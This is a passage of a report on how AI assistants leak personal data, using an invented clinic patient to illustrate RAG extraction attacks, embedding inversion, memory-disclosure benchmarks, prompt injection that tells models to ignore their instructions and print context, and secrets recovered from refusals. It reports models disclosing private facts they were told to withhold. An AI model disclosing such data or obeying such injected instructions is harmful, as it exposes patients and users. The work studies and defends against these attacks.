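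The attack by Lyu and colleagues goes further by tracking which topics the collection covers. After each reply, the attacker's software extracts keywords, groups them into topics and estimates how common each topic is. It then writes the next question about a topic that seems common but that it has explored little. Against a clinic, it might begin with questions about sleep, find from the replies that the letters often concern heart disease, and ask about that next.

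One attack sent 250 questions to each of three models, Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 72B and ChatGPT-4, which retrieved from medical conversations, the Enron emails and invented financial documents. Between 62% and 99.5% of the questions extracted at least one personal detail, such as a phone number or an email address. When ChatGPT-4 retrieved from the medical conversations, the figure was 91.9%, compared with 16.6% for the attack from *The Good and the Bad* and 7.1% for the one from *Follow My Instruction*. At about 26 seconds a question, an attack on the medical collection took less than two hours, and using a commercial model to write the questions cost around two cents.

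These results come from older models in a standard system with no built-in defence or content filter. Lyu and colleagues then tried four defences, one at a time. Rewording the incoming questions, reordering the retrieved passages and summarising them had little effect. Adding random noise to the vectors greatly reduced the number of personal details that leaked, but the amount of noise needed to do this also made the system less useful. They did not test a screen like the one in *LeakDojo*, so it is unclear whether their questions would get past one.

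Lyu and colleagues also give an example from a clinic's assistant. The attacker posed as a 23-year-old with a dark area on a dental scan and asked whether it could be cancer. The reply described another 23-year-old with similar symptoms and gave her name, clinic, city, diagnosis and insurer, which they blanked out for publication.

### Telling a leak from an invention

An attacker who gets a reply like that one still doesn't know whether the patient exists. Language models can write convincing case histories of invented patients, and a reply may combine a real diagnosis from a letter with general medical knowledge and an invented name. When a patient complains that the assistant has revealed someone's details, the clinic can't tell from the reply alone whether the details are real either, but it can search its own files.

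*Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker outside a RAG system can identify which sentences in its answer came from the retrieved documents. The attacker sends the same question to the RAG system and to an ordinary language model without access to the documents. Software splits both answers into sentences and finds the ordinary model's closest match to each sentence from the RAG system. A second program checks whether the matched sentences agree or contradict each other, because "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" look alike to a simple comparison. If the ordinary model wrote nothing similar, the sentence probably came from the documents. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, makes the final decision.

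Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o on more than 100,000 medical conversations, the Enron emails and a mixed collection covering law, finance and health care. The method correctly picked out 91% to 94% of the private content in answers about the medical conversations, 91% to 96% for the emails and 77% to 88% for the mixed collection. Searching the medical answers for patterns such as names and phone numbers found only about 60%.

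These percentages measure how much of the private content already in the answers the attacker could identify, not how much of the collection the attacker obtained. "Private" meant any sentence that came from the retrieved text, whether or not it was about a person. The samples were small, since each collection got 30 questions and only 30% of the labelled sentences went into the test. The highest figure, 95.65%, is consistent with 22 correct answers out of 23. The main tests included no defence.

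The classifier could mistake an invented name for a real one, because either would be missing from the ordinary model's answer. An attacker could check by asking again in different words, since a name taken from a letter should recur more reliably than a guess. Neither the attacker nor an outside researcher can be certain without seeing the letter, so public reports of leaks from assistants are hard to assess unless the operator checks its records.

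### Stored vectors reveal their text

An attacker who steals or is given a copy of the vector database doesn't need to go through the assistant. Software can reconstruct a passage's words from its vector, because the vector has to preserve much of the passage's meaning for the search to work. Some organisations delete the text and keep only the vectors, believing that nobody can read a list of numbers, but the personal data in the text can still be recovered.

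In the best-known method, a model trained on many pairs of texts and vectors makes a first guess at the text. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model the clinic uses and compares the resulting vector with the stolen one. A second model uses the difference to improve the guess, and the process repeats. In 2023, Morris and colleagues used this method to recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly in their best setting.

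Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, repeated the attack on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, with up to five rounds of correction. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones word for word, ignoring capitalization. For Mistral's model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. The attacker needs the vectors, some computing power, and access to the embedding model, which anyone can buy. Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embedder took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

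One sentence of Ms Halvorsen's message, "I started sertraline 50 mg two weeks ago and I'm hardly sleeping", is about the length they tested. Her whole message is roughly three times as long, and a hospital letter is much longer, so the clinic should not expect half its letters to be recoverable word for word. The health-related texts were also questions, not patient records, and many may have followed stock phrasing that a model could partly guess without the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not test for this or measure how often names, doses and dates, the details that would matter most to her, came out correctly. But a reconstruction can be harmful without being exact. "I began taking sertraline two weeks ago and can't sleep" would still disclose her treatment.

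Newer attacks need less preparation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recovered the main meaning of texts without training a separate model for each embedder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes *Zero2Text*, which has a general language model propose sentences and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target. It needs no leaked pairs of text and vector, only query access to the embedding model. However, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, concludes that attacks on single vectors have become less effective as RAG systems have grown more complex, though combining several related vectors gives more readable results.

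A vector made from Ms Halvorsen's letter is therefore information about her, and the clinic should treat it as personal data. Even an attacker who cannot reconstruct the letter could test a guess, such as that she takes sertraline, by turning it into a vector and measuring how close it is to the stored ones. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored vectors the access controls and retention periods that suit the original text. When the clinic deletes a letter, it has to delete its vectors too.

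### Checking permission before the letter enters the prompt

A clinic could try to catch Ms Halvorsen's letter by inspecting each answer before it goes out. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, argues that this is too late, because the model has already processed the letter. Removing her name from the answer doesn't undo the letter's influence on the rest of it. An answer can also pass inspection even though the prompt contained data it shouldn't have. The assistant might send Lund a good reply about blood pressure tablets while the psychiatrist's letter remains in its context, in the logs and on the servers of the company that runs the model.

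Liu proposes a rule for assistants that remember conversations with different people. Each stored item carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it, called its audience. Before building a prompt, the system establishes who will see the answer. If V is the set of current viewers and A is the audience of an item, the item may enter the prompt only if

V ⊆ A,

meaning that every viewer already belonged to the audience. The assistant's owner belongs to every audience.

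Suppose Ms Halvorsen discussed her sleep with a nurse, and the assistant recorded the conversation. The record's audience is Ms Halvorsen and the nurse. The record may enter the prompt if she writes to the assistant alone, but not if Lund, another patient, does. It also stays out if the two patients join a group chat about sleeping problems, because Lund would see the answer.

If the system can't establish who is present, the rule admits only public items, because anyone might be there. The rule also prevents a false note that an attacker plants in one conversation from reaching anyone outside that conversation's audience, although the note can still mislead the people within it.

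The order of the steps also affects the quality of the answers. Suppose the search fetches the three closest passages for Lund, and the system then removes two that he may not read. No one else's letter reaches the model, but Lund's answer rests on a single passage. If the system instead searches only the passages he may read, it can fetch three. Liu's implementation does this for long-term memory. For a store that links facts about people in a network, it fetches first and removes afterwards, still before building the prompt. That store can also contain summaries that merge facts from several conversations. Nobody can check these fact by fact, so Liu withholds them from everyone but the owner.

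The system should give the same reply whether an item is forbidden or does not exist. If Ms Halvorsen's former husband asked for the psychiatrist's letter and the assistant said he lacked permission to see it, he would learn that the letter exists. Liu's direct lookup returns an identical "not found" in both cases.

In Liu's tests, no forbidden fact entered the prompt in any of 79 invented scenarios, which included attempts to pry, planted notes and contradictory information about who was present. The system admitted everything it should have, and it fell back to public information in all 16 cases that required it. The tests are a useful check that the software follows the rule, but they do not measure resistance to attack. A simple membership test decides what to admit, so the design ensures that no forbidden fact gets through. The comparison systems had no such test and admitted the forbidden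 facts by definition. Liu also assumes that the messaging service identifies the participants correctly. If Lund were logged in at the clinic's front desk under Ms Halvorsen's name, the system would give him her letters.

A check of this kind limits what extraction attacks can achieve. If the search considers only passages that Lund may read, he gets only those passages, even if his message makes the model repeat its entire context. The protection does not depend on whether the model follows the instruction, which varied greatly in *LeakDojo*. It is weaker against staff, because a nurse with access to every patient's letters could still use the assistant to copy them far faster than by opening each one.

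Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant, and it would be too strict for a clinic. A duty doctor who started last week was not present at any of Ms Halvorsen's earlier appointments, so the rule would withhold the records needed to treat her. The clinic would have to base permission on roles, such as "doctors now treating this patient", and keep those roles up to date. Even then, the system would let the duty doctor who is also her sister-in-law retrieve her letter, whether the doctor was treating Ms Halvorsen that evening or was just curious.

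## How well do assistants judge which personal facts belong in an answer?

A permission check compares each stored item with the people who will see the answer. It helps little when someone's own assistant writes to an outsider on their behalf. Suppose Ms Halvorsen has a personal assistant, separate from the clinic's, that holds her calendar, her email and notes from past conversations. She is allowed to see all of it and her manager at the bus company almost none of it, but a letter to him has to contain some of it. The assistant has to pick the right facts for the letter, even though no attacker is involved.

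### Scoring a letter to an employer

Ms Halvorsen asks the assistant to write to her manager to arrange cover for Tuesday morning, when she sees her psychiatrist. The assistant's draft says, "I have an appointment about my depression on Tuesday morning, so I can't drive the Ostley school route." A tester scores the draft by first marking each fact the assistant has stored about her as needed or inappropriate for this letter, then checking which of those facts the draft contains.

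| Stored fact | Label for this letter | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| She drives the Ostley school route | Needed | Yes |
| She can't work on Tuesday morning | Needed | Yes |
| She will be back by 11 | Needed | No |
| She has a diagnosis of depression | Inappropriate | Yes |
| She takes sertraline | Inappropriate | No |
| She is divorced | Inappropriate | No |
| She is behind with her rent | Inappropriate | No |
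| She has been sleeping badly | Disputed | No |

The draft contains two of the three needed facts, so its completeness is 67%. It reveals one of the four inappropriate facts, so its violation rate is 25%. Both scores are necessary because a blank page would have no violations and a copy of the whole memory would be complete. The disputed fact doesn't count toward either score. A manager responsible for children's safety might claim a right to know that a driver isn't sleeping, while Ms Halvorsen might answer that her fitness to drive is a matter for her doctor.

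Each label depends on both the fact and the task. The diagnosis, for example, would be needed in a letter to a new doctor.

### From meeting notes to life histories

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of this kind. In the first two of its four levels, a model rates how sensitive some information is, first alone and then with a given recipient and purpose. The third level presents a story in which one person could reveal another's secret, for instance to comfort someone with the same illness.

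The fourth level uses 20 invented meetings. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as her health, and agree to keep it from her. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins, and the model has to write a summary for all the participants. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries and left out the public fact in 10%. For ChatGPT, the figures were 57% and 27%. InstructGPT, an older model, revealed the secret in only 9% but left out the public fact in 64%.

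The models had instructions to protect privacy, and GPT-4's sensitivity ratings at the first level correlated closely with people's (0.86). The problem was in applying that knowledge. Mireshghallah and colleagues read ChatGPT's written reasoning in stories where it revealed the secret. In about half of these cases, the reasoning included an acknowledgment that privacy mattered, but ChatGPT revealed the secret anyway. In another 38%, the reasoning was based on the assumption that the listener already knew.

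Each ConfAIde meeting has one secret and one public fact, whereas an assistant with stored memories may hold hundreds of facts that belong in some letters but not in others. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation. Each invented person has a name, age and address, plus facts written by a language model about three events in their life, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. The facts cover nine areas, including health, money, housing and legal matters. The ten profiles in the main test average 147 facts each.

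The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying for a loan from a bank's loan officer. To label each pair of fact and task, they had GPT-5 answer ten times as each of three kinds of people: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. Each task had an average of about seven needed facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

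Each model received the whole profile and wrote five drafts for every task. Another model checked which facts the drafts stated. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in even one draft where it did not belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
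| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Each profile went through about 230 drafts, and the 69% for Qwen-3 is the share of facts that appeared in at least one draft that should have left them out, among facts that a draft should sometimes withhold. It is not the share of letters that contained a leak. Completeness is an average over drafts, so the two columns can't be compared directly. GPT-4o leaked least, but it also left out more than half of what its letters needed.

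For example, models wrote letters that leaked a change in blood pressure medication to a university's financial aid office, a divorce case number to a personnel department, and a suspended nursing licence to a landlord. Models often chose the right subject but included too many facts about it. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14.3% of the financial facts it should not have received.

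### Why violations grow with use

Counting a fact as leaked after a single slip suits privacy, because a manager who has read about a diagnosis can't unread it. It also means that the score rises with use. If the assistant next asks Ms Halvorsen's landlord for more time to pay and mentions her divorce, two of the four facts in the example have leaked, although each letter revealed only one. In general, if a fact has a chance p of slipping into any one draft and the drafts are independent, its chance of leaking at least once in n drafts is

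1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 2%, that comes to about 55% after 40 drafts.

With one draft per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five drafts per task, it reached 25.1%. If every fact had been equally likely to leak in each draft, five drafts would have produced about 40%, so some facts must have leaked repeatedly. But many leaked in only some drafts from the same prompt, so a builder who tests each letter once can miss them.

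GPT-5's violations also rose steadily as Mireshghallah and colleagues enlarged the memory by adding inappropriate facts to five profiles. The needed facts stayed constant, and the letters became no more complete. Larger Qwen-3 models did better only up to a point. Letting a model reason before writing reduced violations with little loss of completeness.

GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also supplied the labels. The checking model counted a fact only if the draft stated it in full, so it did not count hints or anything a recipient could infer by combining harmless facts.

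All eight models are now old. Researchers have since used *CIMemories* mainly to study the effects of training. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training for discretion cut a small Qwen model's violations after 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training for helpfulness can have the opposite effect.

### Private facts that seem relevant

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, as assistants shared by a team at work. Their 265 invented scenarios cover decisions such as scheduling a meeting or discharging a patient. Written rules determine the right decision in each scenario, and no decision requires an inappropriate fact.

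The scenarios contain three kinds of inappropriate facts. Some are private details attached to a useful fact. For example, to schedule a meeting, the assistant needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she is seeing a doctor. Others are distractors, which seem relevant to the decision but don't count under the rules. The rest are personal details unrelated to the task.

GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single assistant with access to everything, passed on 0.2% of the unrelated details, 35.7% of the attached details and 42.9% of the distractors. If Ms Halvorsen's assistant followed this pattern, it would hardly ever tell her manager about the rent, but it would be much more likely to mention the psychiatrist, who is the reason for the absence.

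Newer models still had this problem. In the same single-assistant design, with a strict instruction to protect privacy, GPT-6 Astra passed on 19.3% of all inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs, Kimi K3 36.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 40.3%. They gathered between 90.6% (Astra) and 98.7% of the needed facts. The percentages can't be compared with those from *CIMemories*, because Gupta and colleagues examined the notes that the assistant made before its decision, not the final message. Some of the inappropriate facts in those notes might never have reached an outsider.

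In another test, each employee had a separate assistant that had to ask the other assistants for information. Violations fell to 11.9% for Astra and 11.4% for Fable, but completeness also fell, to 69.4% and 67.5%. Adding private and shared memory to this design with GPT-5.6 Sol made the assistants better at gathering facts, but it also put more facts within reach of colleagues who should not have had them. That rate rose from between 15% and 28%, depending on the privacy instruction, to between 36% and 50%.

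Filtering the single assistant's notes worked better. The best filter, PrivacyChecker, reduced violations to about 6%, but let through only 77.9% of the needed facts.

### Sorting memories by subject

Many assistants put everything they remember in the prompt as one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sorting the same memories under headings such as health, employment and finance helps. A language model sorted the memories, and in the best version it could add its own headings, such as family.

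The test used 200 cases in which memories from one area of life might intrude on a question about another, and 100 in which a memory was useful. With the plain list, seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, failed an average of 56.2% of the first group. The best version lowered this rate by 8.8 percentage points and helped every model. It also reduced failures to use a helpful memory from 23.3% to 20.7%. A fixed set of headings lowered the first failure rate by 5.7 points, but one model did not improve.

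Other methods stopped more leaks but lost more useful memories. Including only memories whose vectors were close enough to the question's vector reduced leakage to 24.4%, but the models failed to use a helpful memory 71.3% of the time. Telling the models to ignore memories unless clearly necessary reduced leakage to 28.1% but left 31.6% of helpful memories unused. Adding headings to that instruction reduced leakage further, to 25.4%.

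Sorting takes little effort and is worth doing, but nearly half the cases still went wrong. The test cases had about 16 memories each, far fewer than a regular user builds up. Hannoon and colleagues also found that sorting can fail when a memory belongs to more than one area, as a private detail attached to a useful fact often does. For example, "Psychiatrist, Tuesday at 9" is both a health fact and a reason for missing work, and filing it under either heading doesn't separate the private detail from the useful one.

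Separating the part of a fact that the task needs from the part that is private can help. In one *PiSAs* task, violations fell substantially when the assistant received a clean version of each needed fact ("unavailable on Tuesday until 11") and a note on what was private. But someone has to decide in advance which part the task will need, which is the judgment the assistant was supposed to make.

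### What commercial assistants keep

The researchers in these experiments knew exactly what was in the memory, but Ms Halvorsen might not. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal facts each, worked the facts into ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember them, and later checked what the assistants had kept.

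ChatGPT kept 80.7% of the facts and Claude 31.3%. Specific questions such as "Do you remember my blood type?" revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory pages showed users. Pasting in text that contained words like "remember" made the assistants store more, including health and sexual details. A user who forwards an email for summarising could trigger this by accident.

Deleting the memories and the chat history did not always work. Two days later, ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of the specific questions correctly, Copilot 23.8%, Claude 0.6% and Gemini none. Lucky guesses would count as correct, but the researchers chose unusual values to make them unlikely.

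Jarin and colleagues tested disclosure to outsiders only on Gemini, because no other assistant they studied would send an email by itself. Its emails revealed stored facts that were absent from the current conversation in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 facts were revealed at least once. The revealed facts included a miscarriage, heavy drinking and a family's rejection of a gay son or daughter. Identifiers leaked much less often, at about 10%, so protection aimed at names and numbers would have missed the most sensitive material.

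This shows that such a leak is possible in a commercial product, but it doesn't measure how often it happens. The researchers assumed prompts that were hostile or that accidentally triggered the disclosure, and an ordinary request for a letter might leak less. The assistants may also have changed since July.

### When people disagree about the norm

Every score in these tests depends on someone's view of what is appropriate. ConfAIde's third level used clear cases. A majority of five raters favoured revealing the secret in only nine of its 270 stories. *CIMemories* left out unclear cases. Profiles had 147 facts on average, of which about 90 had a label for a given task, so the scores excluded nearly two fifths of the pairs of fact and task. Ms Halvorsen's poor sleep would probably be among those excluded. The reported violations are therefore fairly blatant, but the scores don't measure how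 assistants handle the unclear cases, where they most need judgment.

For *PiSAs*, Gupta and colleagues compared their labels with those of human annotators on three of the nine kinds of task, all from information technology. The two sets of labels matched in 86.5% of cases on whether a fact was appropriate for the task, and in 80.6% on who might know it. An assistant that followed the human annotators exactly would therefore still have been marked as committing some violations. The annotators were specialists judging office decisions in their own field, where written rules settled what mattered, so agreement would presumably be lower on what a daughter's assistant may tell her mother.

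Taheri and colleagues interviewed twelve disabled adults, whose preferences about what an assistant should remember and use differed widely. They mostly discussed facts that reappeared in later answers to them, not in letters to outsiders. One participant did not want an assistant to remember questions about "feminine health". Another wanted it to remember everything, as long as nobody else could open the account. A third used separate assistants for business and private life, and was annoyed when a search for a restaurant to visit with a friend brought up a diet. A fourth would not have minded getting advice for a friend that was tailored to the participant's own needs.

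Several participants agreed on how much to say. Six of the twelve, asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, first described giving it an instruction rather than a diagnosis, such as asking for text without stray punctuation because they used a screen reader. The same habit would solve much of the problem with Ms Halvorsen's letter, since her manager needs to know when she is away, not why. Some requests do need the reason. One participant named an anxiety disorder when asking for feedback on their writing, because the request for gentle comments made little sense without it.

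Asking users to set the rules in advance may not work either. Eight participants discussed a control that would let users choose whether the assistant remembers each message, and four rejected it. One explained that nobody can say beforehand when a fact will become relevant. Another suggested that whenever the assistant uses a remembered fact, it should explain where the fact came from and why it is bringing it up. The assistant could do this before sending a letter. Ms Halvorsen would then see that the draft mentions her depression and could take it out, or leave it in if she and her manager are old friends.

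## Does telling a model to keep data secret work?

Ms Halvorsen can read one letter before her assistant sends it, but a busy clinic can't rely on its nurses to spot every stray detail in hundreds of drafts. The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Never reveal one patient's details to another." This makes accidental disclosures less common, but it does much less to stop someone who is trying to extract the data. In some models, the instruction also leaves a trace that a determined attacker can read.

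### Instructions under attack

The instruction is just more text in the model's context. It makes the model less likely to write Ms Halvorsen's name, but the letter about her is still in the prompt, and the user's message can make the name more likely again. An attacker can do this by prompt injection, which means putting a competing instruction into text that the model will read.

In *SD-RAG*, Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) tested how well two small models follow instructions to keep data secret. They gave the models invented articles and rules such as hiding patients' names. The models followed about 50% of the relevant rules when answering ordinary questions, but 20% when the question also told them to disregard their instructions and print their context.

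In *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the attacks. They scored leakage so that an unprotected RAG system gets 1 and a system without documents gets 0. With a strict instruction in place, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 0.96 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.83. Listing the exact details the model must not output was no better for three of the four models. For the fourth, Gemini, it lowered the score to 0.55 but nearly halved the usefulness of the answers.

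Demonstrations are no easier to protect. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent malicious questions to four open models whose prompts contained private examples, and scored how closely the answers matched the private text. The average score was 48.3 out of 100 with no defence and 49.2 with an instruction. With the instruction, Qwen-2.5-32B's score fell from 45.8 to 25.5, but LLaMA-3.1-8B's score doubled. Instructions worked better against direct requests to repeat what an earlier user had said, which succeeded 28.8% of the time without an instruction and 12.8% with one.

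These models are all small or old by now, and newer ones may follow the builder's instruction more reliably. But the clinic would be relying on the model to follow the right one of two conflicting instructions every time.

### Checking the answer as the model writes it

The clinic could instead enforce the rule with software. In the simplest version, a program lists the personal details in the retrieved passages and masks any that appear in the finished answer. When Yao and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, leakage fell to 0.17, but usefulness fell to 0.56, compared with 1 for the unprotected system. The mask also relies on exact wording, and when they made the model paraphrase the details, leakage with the mask rose to 0.94. Llama Guard, a general safety model that withholds answers it classifies as sensitive, missed most leaks even without paraphrasing.

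Masking comes too late to change the direction of the answer. Suppose the assistant is writing to Peter Lund: "Another patient had the same trouble. Ines Halvorsen…" If a program deletes only the name, the sentence still needs a name, and the model may write the same one again. ABack, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, rewrites from an earlier point. It checks each token of the answer against the same list of details. When a token could begin a listed detail, the system generates five more tokens and checks them before adding them to the answer. If it finds a leak, it searches the previous 15 tokens for the point where the answer began to lead to the disclosure, and has the model rewrite from there. The new sentence might say that many people sleep badly after a new prescription.

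With ABack, leakage on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.11 and usefulness was 0.83. Forced paraphrasing raised leakage to 0.49 when the system looked for exact matches, but only to 0.14 when it compared meanings. The average time per question rose from 2.4 to 6.0 seconds. Yao and colleagues used invented medical and financial records and put every personal detail on the forbidden list. The clinic's list would have to depend on the reader, or the system would withhold Ms Halvorsen's own dose from her.

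Self-Sanitize, a method by Fu and colleagues, monitors the model's internal activity instead of its words. As the model produces each token, a small classifier uses the numbers in one of the model's later layers to estimate the probability that the answer is violating someone's privacy. The system averages this estimate over several tokens to avoid false alarms, and withholds the newest tokens from the user in the meantime. If the average crosses a threshold, the system discards the withheld tokens, inserts an instruction to repair the answer, and has the model continue from the text already shown.

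The classifier was about 97% accurate and usually needed fewer than ten tokens to detect a leak. The average leakage score for private demonstrations fell from 48.3 to 7.9, while the score for answers to honest questions barely changed, from 43.4 to 42.0. The classifier increased computing by about 2% and delay by about 8%. Having a second copy of the model review each request reduced the leakage score to 10.4, but also lowered the score for honest questions to 18.4.

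Self-Sanitize therefore takes much less computation than ABack, but it needs access to the model's internals. A clinic that uses a model through a company's interface could not install Self-Sanitize, but Yao and colleagues ran ABack on Gemini through such an interface.

### Removing restricted text first

*SD-RAG* applies privacy rules before the retrieved passages reach the answering model. The clinic writes its rules in ordinary language, and software attaches each rule to the passages whose vectors are closest to it. When a question comes in, the system fetches the relevant passages and their rules. A language model then edits the passages to fit the rules, without seeing the question. The answering model receives only the edited passages, so an instruction hidden in the question can't make it reveal what the first model removed.

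Al Masoud and colleagues tried two kinds of editing. One redacts restricted details by replacing them with placeholders, and the other rephrases the passage. In the table, privacy is the share of relevant rules that the answers obeyed, and completeness is how much of the permitted information the answers contained.

| Defence | Privacy, honest questions | Privacy, under attack | Completeness, honest questions |
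|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 50% | 20% | 69% |
| Rephrasing first | 73% | 59% | 62% |
| Placeholders first | 83% | 78% | 60% |

Placeholders protected the data best under attack, but they removed some useful content and required at least one more model call for each question. Even with honest questions, the answers broke about one rule in six, because the editor is also a language model and misses things. The test used only 20 invented articles.

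The design also relies on the documents containing no planted instructions, since those would reach the editor. And it can't hide information that the question supplies. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of a police database with a rule to hide the names of minor offenders. Someone who asks what John Doe did may learn that "a man" did not pay for parking, and can conclude that the man was Doe. Similarly, Ms Halvorsen's former husband could ask what Ines Halvorsen takes for her depression and learn that "the patient" takes sertraline. The clinic would still need a permission check to keep her letter out of the search.

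### What a refusal can give away

In the measurements so far, a leak counts only if the answer contains the data in some form. *ContextLeak*, which plants unique strings in demonstrations and tries to extract them, likewise counts a refusal as no leak. Fairoze and colleagues asked what an attacker can learn from a model that has refused.

Researchers put a secret number into the instructions of eight commercial models and told each model never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They then asked for the number directly in five ways, including an order to ignore all previous instructions. The models refused all 160 requests.

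The attack used harmless requests instead, such as one for a list of random two-digit numbers. For each model, Fairoze and colleagues used 1,000 made-up secrets of each length and collected ten replies to each request. They trained a decoder, a small language model, to predict the secret from these replies, and tested it on records they had set aside.

The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 44% of four-digit secrets exactly from Gemini, where guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries. The 82% already mentioned for Opus required a stepwise attack, in which the attacker infers the first digit, asks for numbers that begin with it, and repeats this for the next digit. Without it, the figure was 44%. With eight-digit secrets, the best result was from Gemini, where the decoders recovered 41% of individual digits, compared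 with 10% for guessing.

These results are for the most revealing of 18 requests and the best decoder. Recipes and creative paragraphs revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. However, the words in a reply can reveal a secret too. In another test, the models answered 178 real users' prompts while keeping a single digit secret. Even after Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from Opus's replies, a decoder that compared the meaning of the replies identified the secret 61% of the time.

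Practising for the two-digit attack on Opus cost about $134, and practising for the stepwise four-digit attack cost about $5,000. An attacker pays this once and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues explain most of this leakage by suppression. A model that has to protect a number tends to avoid it even when asked for random numbers, and the gap shows which number it is avoiding. They measure suppression as

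1 − P(secret) / P(uniform),

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the protected number and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if all numbers were equally likely. A score of 0 means that the secret appears as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that it never appears.

There are 100 two-digit numbers, including 00 to 09, so P(uniform) is 1/100. In 5,000 random draws, each number should appear about 50 times. Opus had a suppression score of 0.63, so its secret would appear at 37% of the normal rate, or about 18 times. Random variation would very rarely produce a gap that large. But language models also produce some numbers often and others rarely, so a simple count could mislead the attacker. So the decoder has to learn what the model's replies look like under many different secrets.

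Of the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked it more (rank correlation 0.95). Most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leaked and models that didn't. Among the models that leaked, the order is less clear. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus but leaked less. Stronger evidence for this link comes from prompts that contained several numbers of the same length, where the decoders could recover only the protected number and did no better than chance on the others.

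If suppression is the cause, a more forceful instruction could make the secret easier to find. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction's wording. The table shows the percentage of digits recovered from two-digit secrets, where guessing would recover 10%.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short line | Confidential memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
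| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

For Opus, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, the long policy, with its numbered list of prohibitions, led to the most leakage. Gemini leaked about equally under every wording, and GPT-5.4 nano didn't leak under any. The decoders were trained only on the standard instruction, so a decoder trained on the short line might recover more from it than these figures suggest. Each figure is also based on only ten different secrets.

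*Can You Keep a Secret?* reports a similar effect in stories. A reader tried to tell which of two stories came from a model that had been given a particular secret word. Telling the model not to mention or hint at the word lowered the reader's success rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for three models, but left it at 78% for Opus 4.6. A stronger order to avoid every related theme cut the reader's success with Opus to 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model overcompensated. When told to hide "patience", for example, it wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. A reader who knew about this could choose the other story and be right 75% of the time.

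The stronger order still helped somewhat. Readers who had 20 guesses named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials without it and in only two with it. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models told much the same jokes whatever the secret was. A brief, formulaic reply from the clinic may likewise reveal little about the secret, though nobody has tested one.

### How far this threatens personal data

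A four-digit PIN is easy to test, but most of the clinic's data is ordinary prose. Fairoze and colleagues tested something closer to this. They gave Opus 4.6 random sets of 15 memories belonging to an invented person from *CIMemories* and asked it to write routine emails. The attacker had to decide whether a particular memory had been in the context.

The attacker's score was the share of present memories it flagged minus the share of absent ones it wrongly flagged. A trained classifier scored 0.319, while a language model that read the emails looking for any statement of the memory scored 0.058. From one email about productivity at work, the classifier detected that the context included a note about reading two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned.

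The classifier flagged 63.8% of the memories that were present, which means it also flagged about 31.9% of those that were absent. Suppose Ms Halvorsen's manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her assistant has a note about depression. A positive result would raise that to about 67%, which might strengthen a suspicion but would not confirm it. The test also covered only one person's profile, and the classifier had been trained on memories from that profile. The manager would also have to know which facts to test for.

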